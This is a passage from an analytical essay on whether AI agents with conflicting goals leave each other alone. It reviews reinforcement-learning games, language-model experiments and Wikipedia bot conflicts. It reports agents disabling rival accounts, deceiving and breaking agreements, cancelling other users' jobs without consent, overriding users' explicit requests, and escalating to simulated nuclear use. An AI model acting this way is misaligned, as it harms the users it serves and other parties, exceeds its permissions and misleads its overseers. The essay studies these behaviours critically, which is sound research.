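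In Gathering, both agents want the same fruit. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a 2018 paper on learned cooperation, adds a game that is closer to the case of the prime finder and the climate modeller. One agent earns 1 point for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and the other earns 0.5 for an apple and 1 for a pear. Suppose one apple and one pear grow in each round. If each agent takes only its favourite, each earns 1 point. If both go after both fruits with equal success, each averages 0.75, while an agent that gets both fruits earns 1.5. The paper reports that this game, too, is a form of Prisoner's Dilemma. Because their tastes differ, each agent gives up less by leaving the other's favourite alone, but the temptation to take it would disappear only if that fruit were worthless to the agent. The prime finder and the climate modeller face a similar temptation over electricity,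 which is useful to both.

These early agents were tiny. The standard network in Gathering had two hidden layers of 32 units, with roughly 34,000 adjustable numbers. Researchers still use the game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models produce the agents' policies, which are their rules for choosing actions, and the map has about 120 places where apples grow. The agents can still share the apples peacefully or attack their rivals to monopolise them.

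### Overuse and exclusion

Apples in Gathering grow back whatever the agents do, but in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents could destroy their own supply. A missing apple had a 10 per cent chance of growing back at each step if more than four others grew nearby, a 1 per cent chance if only one or two did, and no chance if there were none. One hit from a beam removed an agent for 25 steps.

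For about the first 900 rounds of training, or episodes, apples were plentiful and the agents learned not to fire at each other because it brought no benefit. Then they became so efficient at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. They began to recover after about 1,500 episodes. They learned that removing a rival left more apples for themselves, first when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. Anyone who observed only the first 900 episodes would have thought the agents peaceful, because the agents had not yet encountered a situation in which attacking benefited them.

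As the fighting spread, the harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level. Because some agents were always out of the game, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. Agents that never attack can therefore still ruin each other if they share a supply. The prime finder and the climate modeller could leave each other's machines alone and still overload a cooling system they both need.

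A border can prevent this kind of overuse. In another version, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, where it harvested sustainably. It moved less and earned more than the others, who generally exhausted the rest of the map. This arrangement resembles private property, but it is not neutral coexistence, because the other eleven agents could not strike back.

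Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam, however many others used it. The only equilibrium was for every agent to fire, even though the average harvest would have been highest if seven agents had not fired. In terms of the hawk-dove game, the agents had not settled on a rule that the holder keeps what it has.

Perolat and colleagues also built maps with walled regions, on which every agent had a beam. Regions with a single entrance were the easiest to guard and led to the most unequal harvests. The first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared when all the regions were equally fertile, but when one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Learning first brought no such advantage on maps with several entrances or no inner walls.

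### Settling borders without words

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tested how well trained agents perform alongside unfamiliar ones. One of their games, Territory: Rooms, closely resembles neutral coexistence. Nine agents start in separate rooms with walls made of blocks. An agent claims a block by touching it or firing a claiming beam at it, and after 100 steps the block starts to give its owner an average of 0.01 points per step. A block claimed at the start of a 1,000-step episode yields about 9 points.

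The claiming beam can colour two blocks at once, so an agent can claim the far side of a thick wall without leaving its room. One hit from the agents' other beam, which is destructive, removes an agent for the rest of the episode and frees everything it has claimed, and two hits destroy a block permanently. The agents cannot talk, but the rooms are an obvious way to divide the territory, like Schelling's focal points. An agent that invades a neighbour leaves its own room unguarded, which gives its other neighbours a reason to invade.

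The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO. In one version, each agent earned its own points. In the other, each agent received the group's average, which gave them all a common goal. The researchers then stopped the training and placed the agents among aggressors they had never met. The table shows the average score of the tested agents, excluding the aggressors.

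| Agents under test | Nine agents from the same training group | Eight agents and one aggressor | One agent and eight aggressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own points | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 |
| OPRE, own points | 220.3 | 158.0 | 6.2 |
| V-MPO, own points | 54.4 | 128.0 | 5.7 |
| A3C, shared points | 199.4 | 160.4 | 12.9 |
| OPRE, shared points | 112.2 | 70.6 | 15.3 |
| V-MPO, shared points | 233.3 | 161.5 | 4.3 |
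| Agents trained among these aggressors | – | 203.8 | 273.4 |
| Agents acting at random | 10.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 |

An agent would score 236 by holding about 26 blocks for the whole episode. With two of the three algorithms, agents that pursued their own points scored higher when playing each other than agents with a common goal did, so agents did not have to merge their goals to do well. Nine copies of a single A3C agent also did well, averaging 230.2. These results suggest that the A3C agents mostly kept to a peaceful division, but the scores measure reward, not the number of attacks. The low score of the V-MPO agents could reflect either fighting or poor learning. V-MPO reached 233.3 with shared points, so it was at least able to learn a profitable division.

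One aggressor reduced the A3C agents' average by about a fifth. A single A3C agent among eight aggressors earned only 27.3, which is what three blocks would yield over a whole episode. Leibo and colleagues designed these tests partly to expose populations that divide the rooms fairly but have forgotten how to defend themselves. The scores are consistent with such forgetting, but an agent that had never learned to defend itself would also do badly.

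An agent that trained among the aggressors earned 273.4, more than any of the tested groups earned among themselves. The aggressors often fought each other, and the researchers explain that a newcomer could do well by waiting for a battle and then claiming the losers' territory. An AI that expected its rivals to weaken each other might therefore have little reason to want peace between them.

The aggressors received no extra reward for attacking. They became aggressive because they trained alongside agents that did receive it. A developer who wanted a peaceful AI would therefore have to consider both its reward and which agents it trains with.

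*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) added a game with less obvious borders. In Territory: Inside Out, five agents start around the edge of a maze. They meet as they move inward and have to settle quickly who gets which part, through their behaviour alone. The maze is different in every episode, so an agent cannot just memorise a border that worked before.

Some of the new tests include a neighbour that does nothing. It cannot start a fight, but it leaves territory for the others to divide. Agapiou and colleagues point out that in the version with rooms, an agent that takes over an idle neighbour's territory may have more than it can guard. That could tempt other neighbours to invade and set off a series of conflicts. A developer that switched off one of several AIs could create the same problem, because the remaining AIs would have to decide who got its machines.

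In Inside Out, even an agent trained to live alone among four aggressors did no better than an agent acting at random, but in the 2021 version of Territory: Rooms, the agent trained among aggressors did very well. The games differ in several ways, so the rooms may not fully explain the difference, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that training alone can make an agent safe among aggressive neighbours.

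### Keeping apart

Agents can also avoid conflict by going somewhere else. In *Neural MMO* (2019), Joseph Suarez and colleagues trained agents to survive on a large map, where they had to find food and water and could fight each other. When all the agents shared one network, they tended to explore along a single long route. Eight populations trained with separate networks spread out into different parts of the map, which reduced competition between them.

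These agents respected each other's territory without being told to and without agreeing on a border. The result supports the forecast that capable agents will often avoid one another, at least while they can find what they need elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about two AIs in one data centre, where moving away from a rival means giving up processors.

*Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems* (2022), by Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, is less encouraging. Harris and Suo extended Turner and colleagues' measure of a single agent's power, which is roughly how well the agent could do from a given position, averaged over many goals it might have. They placed two agents on a small grid and drew their goals independently. Situations that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less, even though neither aimed to oppose the other.

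This supports Tarsney's suggestion that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things. However, it measures how valuable a situation is to each agent, and agents can have conflicting interests over position without attacking each other. The agents in *Neural MMO* also competed for places on the map, and many responded by spreading out.

### Voting for a sovereign

In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) built a game based on Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government. In the Civilization Game, four agents move around a grid of 16 squares and claim each square they enter. On its turn, an agent earns 1 point for every square it holds. It gets 10 extra points for entering another agent's territory, and the victim loses 25. Unlike Gathering, this game rewards invasion directly, so an invasion does not show that the agent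 wanted the land.

This example assumes that each agent holds four squares and leaves out the square that changes hands in an invasion. If nobody invades an agent, it earns 4 points by staying at home and 14 by invading someone. If another agent does invade it, it gets −21 by staying at home and −11 by invading someone too. Invading is therefore better on any single turn, whatever the others do, but constant invasion leaves everyone worse off than peace.

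Four agents with a standard learning algorithm kept invading each other. Long then added three mechanisms. Each agent learned from the others' experiences as if they were its own. The agents also voted regularly on whether to defer to a sovereign, and if more than half voted to defer, all four had to stay on their own land until the next vote. Finally, the sovereign gave every agent a bonus after a successful vote, while agents that had voted to defer lost points if the vote failed. With all three mechanisms, invasions fell to zero during training.

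The rules account for much of this result, because nobody could invade after a successful vote. The agents learned to choose an enforcer, but the experiment does not show that they would have respected each other's land without one. Long also tested the three mechanisms only together, so it is unclear whether the agents needed all of them.

Long then compared the long-run payoffs of agents from the two kinds of training. In one run, two agents trained for peace with the new mechanisms scored 0.459 each, while two ordinary learners scored 0.455 each. When one agent of each kind met, the agent trained for peace scored 0.426 and the ordinary learner 0.446. The peaceful policy is therefore the better choice only if the other agent is at least 69 per cent likely to follow it too. This is a stag hunt, like the security dilemma example with a threshold of 71 per cent, and about two thirds of Long's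 15 runs had the same structure. Peace can thus be the better long-run policy for agents that have enough reason to trust each other, even when invasion is the better move on every turn.

### Different ideas of fairness

Agents that trust each other may still fail to cooperate if they disagree about what they owe each other. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Julian Stastny and colleagues studied agents that were willing to cooperate but had different ideas of a fair outcome. One agent might aim for the largest total reward, for example, and another for a more equal division. Each would keep to its own idea of cooperation and punish a partner that departed from it.

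Agents could cooperate when they shared an idea of fairness, but they often failed to when their ideas differed, because each treated the other's attempt at cooperation as a violation. DiGiovanni described this kind of clash between demands, and here it arose in trained agents. It didn't require either agent to be greedy or hostile.

Stastny and colleagues improved cooperation by training agents that could accept more than one idea of fairness. However, a rival can exploit a flexible agent that will accept the rival's preferred terms. An inflexible agent is harder to exploit but more likely to end up in a pointless conflict. They concluded that flexibility could not remove every failure of this kind.

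Strict neutrality might avoid some of these disputes, because two agents that keep what they already have do not need to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation. They still need to agree on who holds what. The Territory games avoid part of that problem by giving each unclaimed block to whichever agent claims it, but a neighbour can then claim it again.

### Limits of small worlds

All these agents learned from repeated defeats. In Gathering, an agent that left the game came back later in the same episode. In Territory, it stayed out until the next episode, when all the agents started again. Agents could therefore learn by trial and error when an attack was worthwhile and what happened if a neighbour retaliated. An advanced AI considering a single attack on a rival might have no such practice, and a defeat could be permanent. It would have to rely on foresight, which could make it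 more careful or lead it into a mistake that these agents would learn to avoid.

Leibo and colleagues said their model in Gathering covered only the part of cooperative behaviour that comes from habit, not conscious deliberation. Their agents treated each other as part of the environment and did not reason about each other's learning. The agents also took a random action one time in ten, even near the end of training. With eight possible actions, this alone would make an agent fire about 12 times in a 1,000-step episode. Two AIs that could examine each other's code, make binding promises or plan around a deterrent might reach a peace that these agents could not, but they might also find threats and tricks that were not available in the games.

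The designer also fixes what an attack can do. A beam's range stays the same throughout training, and no agent can invent a stronger beam or build a better wall. The agents' skill at using the beam can change, which is why aggression rose late in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, but no agent can gain a sudden technical lead. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether peace would survive such a lead.

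Finally, most of these worlds do not let agents turn their gains into strength. Apples only add points, so an agent that collects a thousand is no faster or better armed than before. Each new episode also restores the original map. If agents could exchange apples for extra agents or better beams, an early lead could grow, and an agent would have to take into account its neighbour's harvest as well as its own. The prime finder is in that position whenever the climate modeller acquires another processor.

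## Experiments with language model agents

Unlike the agents in these small worlds, an agent built on a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including accounts of wars and treaties, so it may predict a neighbour's retaliation without having experienced it. It can also make promises and explain itself. But researchers have less control over its goal. They usually give the goal as an instruction, and earlier training has left the model with other tendencies, such as following rules and being helpful. A model told to find primes might leave a rival's machines alone because its training discouraged hacking, even if an attack would yield more primes.

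### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment similar to the case of the prime finder and the climate modeller. Three instances of the same Claude model each worked from their own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran an application's backend, written in Python. Anthropic told each agent to translate the backend into a different programming language, did not mention the other agents, and observed them for four hours.

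None of the agents had any reason to wish another harm. But when they noticed changes that interfered with their work, they assumed someone was obstructing them on purpose and escalated, for instance by disabling rival accounts. The researchers described the result as a turf war. As in Jervis's security dilemma, the agents mistook a rival's ordinary work for hostility, even though they were all copies of one model.

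However, the set-up made neutrality difficult. The prime finder and the climate modeller each start with their own machines, but these agents all had to change the same program. None of them held it first, so they could not apply the rule that the holder keeps the prize. Each agent could have translated its own copy of the backend, but a user who wanted the running system in a new language might not have accepted that. The agents also learned of their rivals only by encountering them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how agents react to an unexpected rival than about whether informed rivals with separate property would leave each other alone.

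### Games that only one side can win

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a conquest game, based on the board game Risk, in which agents can negotiate. Four players share a map of 12 territories, most of them grouped into four regions. Each player has a secret objective, to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to achieve it wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with another player. The two may agree to attack someone together, send each other troops or refrain from attacking each other, but the rules don't enforce these deals.

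O'Neill and colleagues ran more than 1,100 games with six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. In 82 of the games, one of 40 human volunteers played against three AI agents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with only AI agents. These reference agents, drawn at random from the six models, kept 70.2 per cent of their agreements, while the humans kept 65.4 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 77.7 per cent, significantly more than the humans.

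A rate of 70 per cent is low for a peace that has to last. If each agreement had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, two agents that made five truces in a row would keep all five only 17 per cent of the time. But the researchers did not report a separate rate for non-aggression pacts. These are easier to keep than promises of help because a player can keep one by doing nothing. If half of all agreements were pacts, the agents could have kept 90 per cent of the pacts and 50 per cent of the rest, or the reverse, and the overall rate would still be 70 per cent.

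The researchers also changed the instructions of one agent at a time, using 162 starting positions.

| Added instruction | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| Keep returning to a single partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
| Propose deals that favour you | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Seek troops from others | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
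| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

Agents that dealt mainly with one partner were more reliable, which fits the idea that repeated dealings make promises easier to keep. However, they had been prompted to return to that partner "regardless of circumstances", so they may simply have been following instructions. Their win rate was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Deception clearly improved an agent's chances, but asking for troops raised the win rate almost as much with hardly any change in reliability. The game therefore rewards getting help from others at least as clearly as it rewards betrayal. An agent that could not negotiate at all won only 12.3 per cent of its games.

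Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models much more destructive options. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

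Every game had a winner. Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 per cent of games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory action they took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all choices. Deterrence also mostly failed. After one side took a nuclear action, from an alert to an attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

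In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of using tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent of them. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, but the result makes sense because restraint on the last turn cannot bring any later benefit. Two AIs that expected to share a data centre indefinitely would have no last turn to plan for, unless one of them knew when its developer planned to replace it.

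GPT-5.2's open-ended games also show the danger of one-sided restraint. Its opponents escalated because they came to trust that it would hold back. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game ran to the 40-turn limit, though both sides still turned to nuclear signalling. Believing a rival's statements does not bring peace if the rival credibly intends to attack. Two copies of Claude trusted each other's word about as much as the two copies of GPT-5.2 did, but their game ended in a knockout on the seventh turn.

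### Whether restraint survives imitation

In both of these games, an agent that leaves everyone alone eventually loses. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no rule that forces this, so both players can do well indefinitely. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for this game with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then had GPT-4o turn each strategy into a program. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds.

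"Neutral" here only meant that the prompt asked for neither aggression nor cooperation. The resulting programs behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. They usually began by cooperating and then copied the opponent's last move, and GPT-4o's neutral programs cooperated with each other 99 per cent of the time. The game also has no option to leave the other player alone. However, if cooperating stands for not attacking, the experiment tests whether restrained programs can survive among aggressive ones.

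Willis and colleagues started with 12 players. After each round of matches, the computer copied one player, favouring those with high scores, and the copy replaced a player chosen at random. This continued until only one attitude remained. When the population began with four players of each attitude, GPT-4o's aggressive programs took over in 14 per cent of runs and Claude's in 4 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. When eight of the 12 players were aggressive at the start, aggressive programs took over in 66 per cent of runs for GPT-4o and 36 per cent for Claude.

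The average scores explain why the starting mix mattered. An aggressive GPT-4o program earned 1.81 points per round against another aggressor and 2.26 against a neutral program. A neutral program earned 1.55 against an aggressor and 2.99 against another neutral one. If a fraction *q* of a large population is aggressive and the rest is neutral, neutral programs do better as long as

1.55*q* + 2.99(1 − *q*) > 1.81*q* + 2.26(1 − *q*),

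which holds when *q* is below about 74 per cent. Restraint spreads if enough players already show it, but a single peaceful newcomer among aggressors does worse than they do.

Aggression was more successful in a second version of the experiment, where each move had a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite. When the models had criticised and rewritten their own strategies, Claude's aggressive programs took over 37 per cent of the balanced populations with these errors, compared with 16 per cent without them. Willis and colleagues suggest that random errors help aggressors because a victim cannot tell an attack from an accident. Two AIs whose machines sometimes failed for unrelated reasons would have the same problem.

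Restraint seems harder to sustain in larger groups. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used the same method of turning strategies into code with three newer models and three group games, including one with a shared resource. When players copied whichever strategies earned the most, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and earned little. One likely reason is that a player in a pair can retaliate against the one who wronged it, but a player who stops contributing to a group punishes everyone. Twenty AIs sharing one cooling system would have this problem, while two AIs sharing only a border could retaliate against each other directly.

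### Sharing a town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) left agents together for much longer, running five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them write blogs, propose laws, pay each other, punch each other, steal and set buildings on fire. The instructions described violence and theft as crimes.

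An agent could die only if it ran out of energy or the town voted to remove it. Its energy constantly ran down, and recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. It could also ask for credits or steal them.

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crime | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
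| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose quickly until all had died, within four days | Little |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose, then levelled off | Active but divided |

All ten agents in the Gemini town survived despite constant crime, while the GPT-5-mini agents died out despite committing very little. The GPT-5-mini agents also interacted with each other the least, casting no votes and declaring about one of 90 possible relationships. They may have been less capable, but the rules also made neutrality dangerous, because the legal ways to get credits depended on other agents. The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents cooperated rather than staying neutral.

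The town was also less honest than its crime record suggests. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the town's accounts and confirmed 18 cases of deception, the most of any town. In nearly all of them, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when it still had some. As in Fearon's account of bluffing, the agents had private information about their own needs and a reason to misstate it.

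The paper reports 237 violations in the mixed town, 216 of them by two Gemini agents called Flora and Mira. (It gives the number of fires Flora started as 28 in one place and 56 in another.) A peaceful agent can also be drawn into the conflict, as happened to Kade, one of the two Claude agents. The agent in Kade's role committed no crimes in the Claude town, but in the mixed town Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. The retaliation did not stop Flora, which set 12 fires two days later.

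Akkil and colleagues suggest that the levelling off in the mixed town could mean that the population developed restraint. The deaths of seven of the ten agents could be a simpler explanation, since they left fewer agents to commit crimes or suffer them. A separate automated count of suspected violations rose by 34 on one day near the end and by only three over the next two days. Such a sudden slowdown would be surprising if restraint had spread gradually, but it would fit the loss of a main offender. The paper does not give the cause of each death, so it is unclear how many agents starved and how many the others voted out.

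The researchers ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, but they report detailed figures for only one run of each. They also did not give the agents incompatible terminal goals. All the agents were to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", and the town could in principle keep all ten alive.

### Sharing a budget

Agents with different tasks can harm each other just by using up a shared supply. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of four to 16 researchers an agent with its own queue of jobs, and all the jobs drew on one overnight computing budget. In one scenario, four users had 92 jobs that needed a total of 288 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model produces), but the budget was 100 million. Any agent could start jobs and also shrink or cancel anyone else's.

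The researchers compared three arrangements: one coordinator that acted for all the users, separate agents that could message each other, and separate agents that could not. They scored each by the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator averaged 64 per cent, the agents that could message each other 30 per cent, and those that could not 7 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were lower but in the same order, at 32, 12 and 2 per cent.

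Fighting did not cause most of the loss. Opus 5 agents never cancelled or shut down a neighbour's job without permission or notice, and still got less than half as much value as the coordinator. In larger teams, many agents never acted, and others spent tokens on jobs they could not finish. The coordinator weighs everyone's goals at once, much as a merged AI would. Its score suggests how much AIs might gain by giving up their independence, at least when they share a budget that isn't divided among them. If each agent had owned a fixed share of the tokens, it could not have wasted anyone else's.

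The GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents, by contrast, shut down or shrank someone else's job without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because some of the cancelled jobs were less important than their replacements. Paliskara and colleagues still consider the interference undesirable because the user whose job is cancelled has not agreed to that. These results illustrate the problem with defining conflict as inefficiency, since taking over someone else's job can increase total value.

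Agents did better without conversation when they could see what the others had done. In a simulated clinic, each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment in a full calendar. The agents shared patient notes and the calendar. Opus 5 teams without a messaging tool met the clinic's goals, which included rebooking any patient who lost a slot, in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 69.5 per cent for teams with one. For four of the five models, teams without the tool did at least as well as teams with it. Two neutral AIs might likewise need a reliable public record of which AI is using which machine more than a way to negotiate.

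A shared rule also helped. In another scenario, four agents competed to get their corrections into a software release before a deadline. Left to themselves, Opus 5 agents achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent that dropped the last correction, the figure rose to 97 per cent. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order alone. As in the hawk-dove game, a clear rule about who gives way prevented most of the waste, though here a human had chosen the rule.

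Rules in a prompt were less effective when agents could break them. In a scenario about shared food orders and bookings, at least one agent overrode a user's explicit request in 65 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Instructing agents not to do so made this less common, but a technical lock that stopped an agent from completing the order until it had read its messages helped more. When the researchers reran failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 45.5 per cent of them with no changes and 73.1 per cent with the lock.

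### What explains the results

These experiments differ in at least four ways that could affect whether agents leave each other alone: how scarce resources are, whether only one side can win, what roles the agents have, and which model they use.

| Setting | Can all the agents succeed? | What the prompt adds | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest game | No | Advice to form alliances and adapt | The strongest model keeps 78% of agreements, the mixed group 70% |
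| Nuclear crises | No | A leader's character and the stakes of the crisis | Between 64% and 86% of games with tactical nuclear use |
| Simulated towns | Yes | Ten roles, some of which urge conflict | From no crimes to constant crime |
| Computing budget | Only in part | The user's own jobs and their importance | From none to about seven takeovers per run |

The strongest evidence is for the effect of model choice on agents' behavior, because two experiments changed the model and kept almost everything else the same. In one, the single-model towns all had the same roles, rules and starting resources, but one town had no crime and another collapsed in four days. In the other, which gave agents a limited computing budget, some agents attacked while others facing the same shortage stayed peaceful, so scarcity alone can't explain the attacks.

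Scarcity can still matter, since it made the agents in Gathering more aggressive. But none of these experiments with language models varied scarcity alone. The computing scenarios differed in their jobs as well as their budgets and team sizes.

No one compared play with and without the winner-takes-all rule either, though there is good reason to suspect that the rule affected the results. In the conquest game, the four regions form only two diagonal pairs. A player who needs the north-east and south-west wants neither of the regions that a player with the other pair needs, so both could hold what they want at the same time. Their goals conflict only because the first to finish wins. O'Neill and colleagues designed the game to measure skill at temporary alliances.

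Roles matter too, but less consistently. The town's "conflict mediator" had instructions to manufacture conflict, if necessary with "physical confrontations". In the mixed town a Gemini agent called Anchor had this role, but violations made up only 0.6 per cent of its actions, compared with 7.8 per cent for Flora, whose role was to manage resources. The "risk researcher" committed violations in 3.6 per cent of its actions as a Grok agent in the Grok town and 0.07 per cent as a Claude agent in the mixed one. The nuclear scenarios gave even stronger cues. In one, the text included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and the model playing it unsurprisingly decided to act at once.

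An agent's neighbours may be a fifth influence on its behaviour. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this difference to the norms of the surrounding agents, and conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. That may be right, but Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, so the mix of roles they held also differed between the towns. A fair test would run the same model in the same role many times with different neighbours.

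### A direct test

No experiment described here tests neutral coexistence directly, but one would not be hard to design. Two agents would each control machines that produce 50 units of work per round. One agent would look for primes and the other would refine a climate simulation, and each would know about the other from the start. A log would show which agent held each machine. Each agent could work, strengthen its defences, send messages, trade, or try to seize the other's machines. Its score would be its own output, with no bonus for beating the other. After each round, there would be a 1 per cent chance that the program ended the run, so runs would last 100 rounds on average and the agents could not foresee which round would be the last.

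Varying the damage from an attack would be most informative. With the figures from the first example of the two AIs, an attacker would gain by seizing a passive neighbour's 50 units if it permanently lost 20 units per round as a result, but not if it lost 60.

| What guides the agent | Damage of 20 | Damage of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own output | Attacks | Leaves the other alone |
| A trained reluctance to attack | Leaves the other alone | Leaves the other alone |
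| Strong hostility | Attacks | Attacks |

If the agents stayed peaceful only when attacking meant heavy losses for the attacker, deterrence would be a good explanation. If they stayed peaceful even when attacking meant few losses, their restraint would come from training or instructions, and might not carry over to an AI trained differently. Researchers could then let the agents merge, raise the gains from trade, or announce that one agent would receive twice as many processors ten rounds later. That announcement would test whether the agent about to fall behind attacks early, as Fearon and Powell predict.

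Experiments would need many long runs. If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent in each round, a run of ten rounds would have a 90 per cent chance of staying peaceful, but a run of 100 rounds would have only a 37 per cent chance. Even if 100 long runs passed without an attack, the true rate of attacks could still be as high as about 3 per cent per run. Researchers would also have to record every transfer to distinguish neutrality from trade.

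The agents' reasoning would also be worth recording. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) scored 11 models on their actions, reasoning and messages in 24 mixed-motive games, and found that cooperative behaviour can accompany opportunistic reasoning. If an agent writes that it is waiting for its neighbour's defences to weaken, its peaceful behaviour is only temporary.

Presenting the test as a game could distort the result. O'Neill and colleagues found that a harmless-looking game was enough to get models to deceive and betray in ways they would have refused if asked directly. Some runs should therefore look like ordinary work in a sealed data centre. Others should use models fine-tuned to pursue their task, because instructing a model to find primes may not make that a goal in itself. These experiments would be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 scenarios, and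 running each one once with Opus 5 agents that can talk takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly 46 million per run. At that rate, 100 runs in each of four conditions would take about 18 billion tokens, although runs with two agents should need fewer, since some of those scenarios involve dozens.

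## Automated systems already working at cross purposes

Some automated systems with conflicting goals have operated alongside each other for years. Volunteers' bots edit the same Wikipedia articles, and sellers' software competes for the same customers. Most of these systems are far simpler than language model agents, but they have run for much longer, and nobody built them to study conflict.

### Bots that undo each other's edits

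A Wikipedia bot is a program that makes repetitive edits, such as repairing links, from its own account. A revert is an edit that undoes someone else's by restoring an earlier version of the page. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. Over that period, the average bot on the English edition undid other bots' edits 105 times, while the average human undid other people's edits three times.

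But bots also make far more edits. For every thousand edits on the English edition, bots undid each other about twice and humans 79 times. Tsvetkova and colleagues were more concerned that bots reverted each other back and forth. Among pairs of bots on the English edition with any reverts, 46 per cent had each undone the other's work, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs. Some of the exchanges between bots went on for years.

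Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that bots reverting each other were fighting. They collected 561,936 reverts between bots in articles from seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016, and investigated what the bots had been doing.

In one typical case, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, replacing the hyphen in the title with a dash. The old title remained as a page that redirected readers to the new one. In 2009 another editor put spaces around the dash, and a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect to point to the latest title. Later that year a third editor removed the spaces, and another bot, DarknessBot, pointed the redirect back to the unspaced title. The database records this as one bot undoing another's work, but both were running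 the same code to clean up after people who disagreed about punctuation. Repairs like this and updates to links between language editions made up 95.8 per cent of the reverts.

The amount of conflict in the data depends heavily on the definition.

| What counts as conflict | Share of reverts between bots |
|---|---|
| Any revert | 100% |
| The other bot reverts back on the same article | 6% |
| The pair revert each other more than twice on the same article | 1.5% |
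| Any revert without a known routine purpose | At most 4% |
| No known routine purpose, repeated on the same page, and within 180 days of the original edit | About 0.5% |

The 6 per cent in the table and the 46 per cent in the earlier study are compatible because the first describes reverts within a single article and the second describes pairs of bots across all the articles they edit. Suppose two bots repair links in thousands of articles, and in 100 of those articles one bot reverts the other once. If either bot is equally likely to make each revert, each will almost certainly have reverted the other at least once, even though they never reverted each other back and forth on the same article.

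Some bots did repeatedly undo each other's edits. Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form, which FrescoBot shortened every month or two. Mathbot restored the long form the next day. This happened 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, until someone told the owner, who fixed the problem. In 2016 a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, even though their owners agreed completely about what the bots should do.

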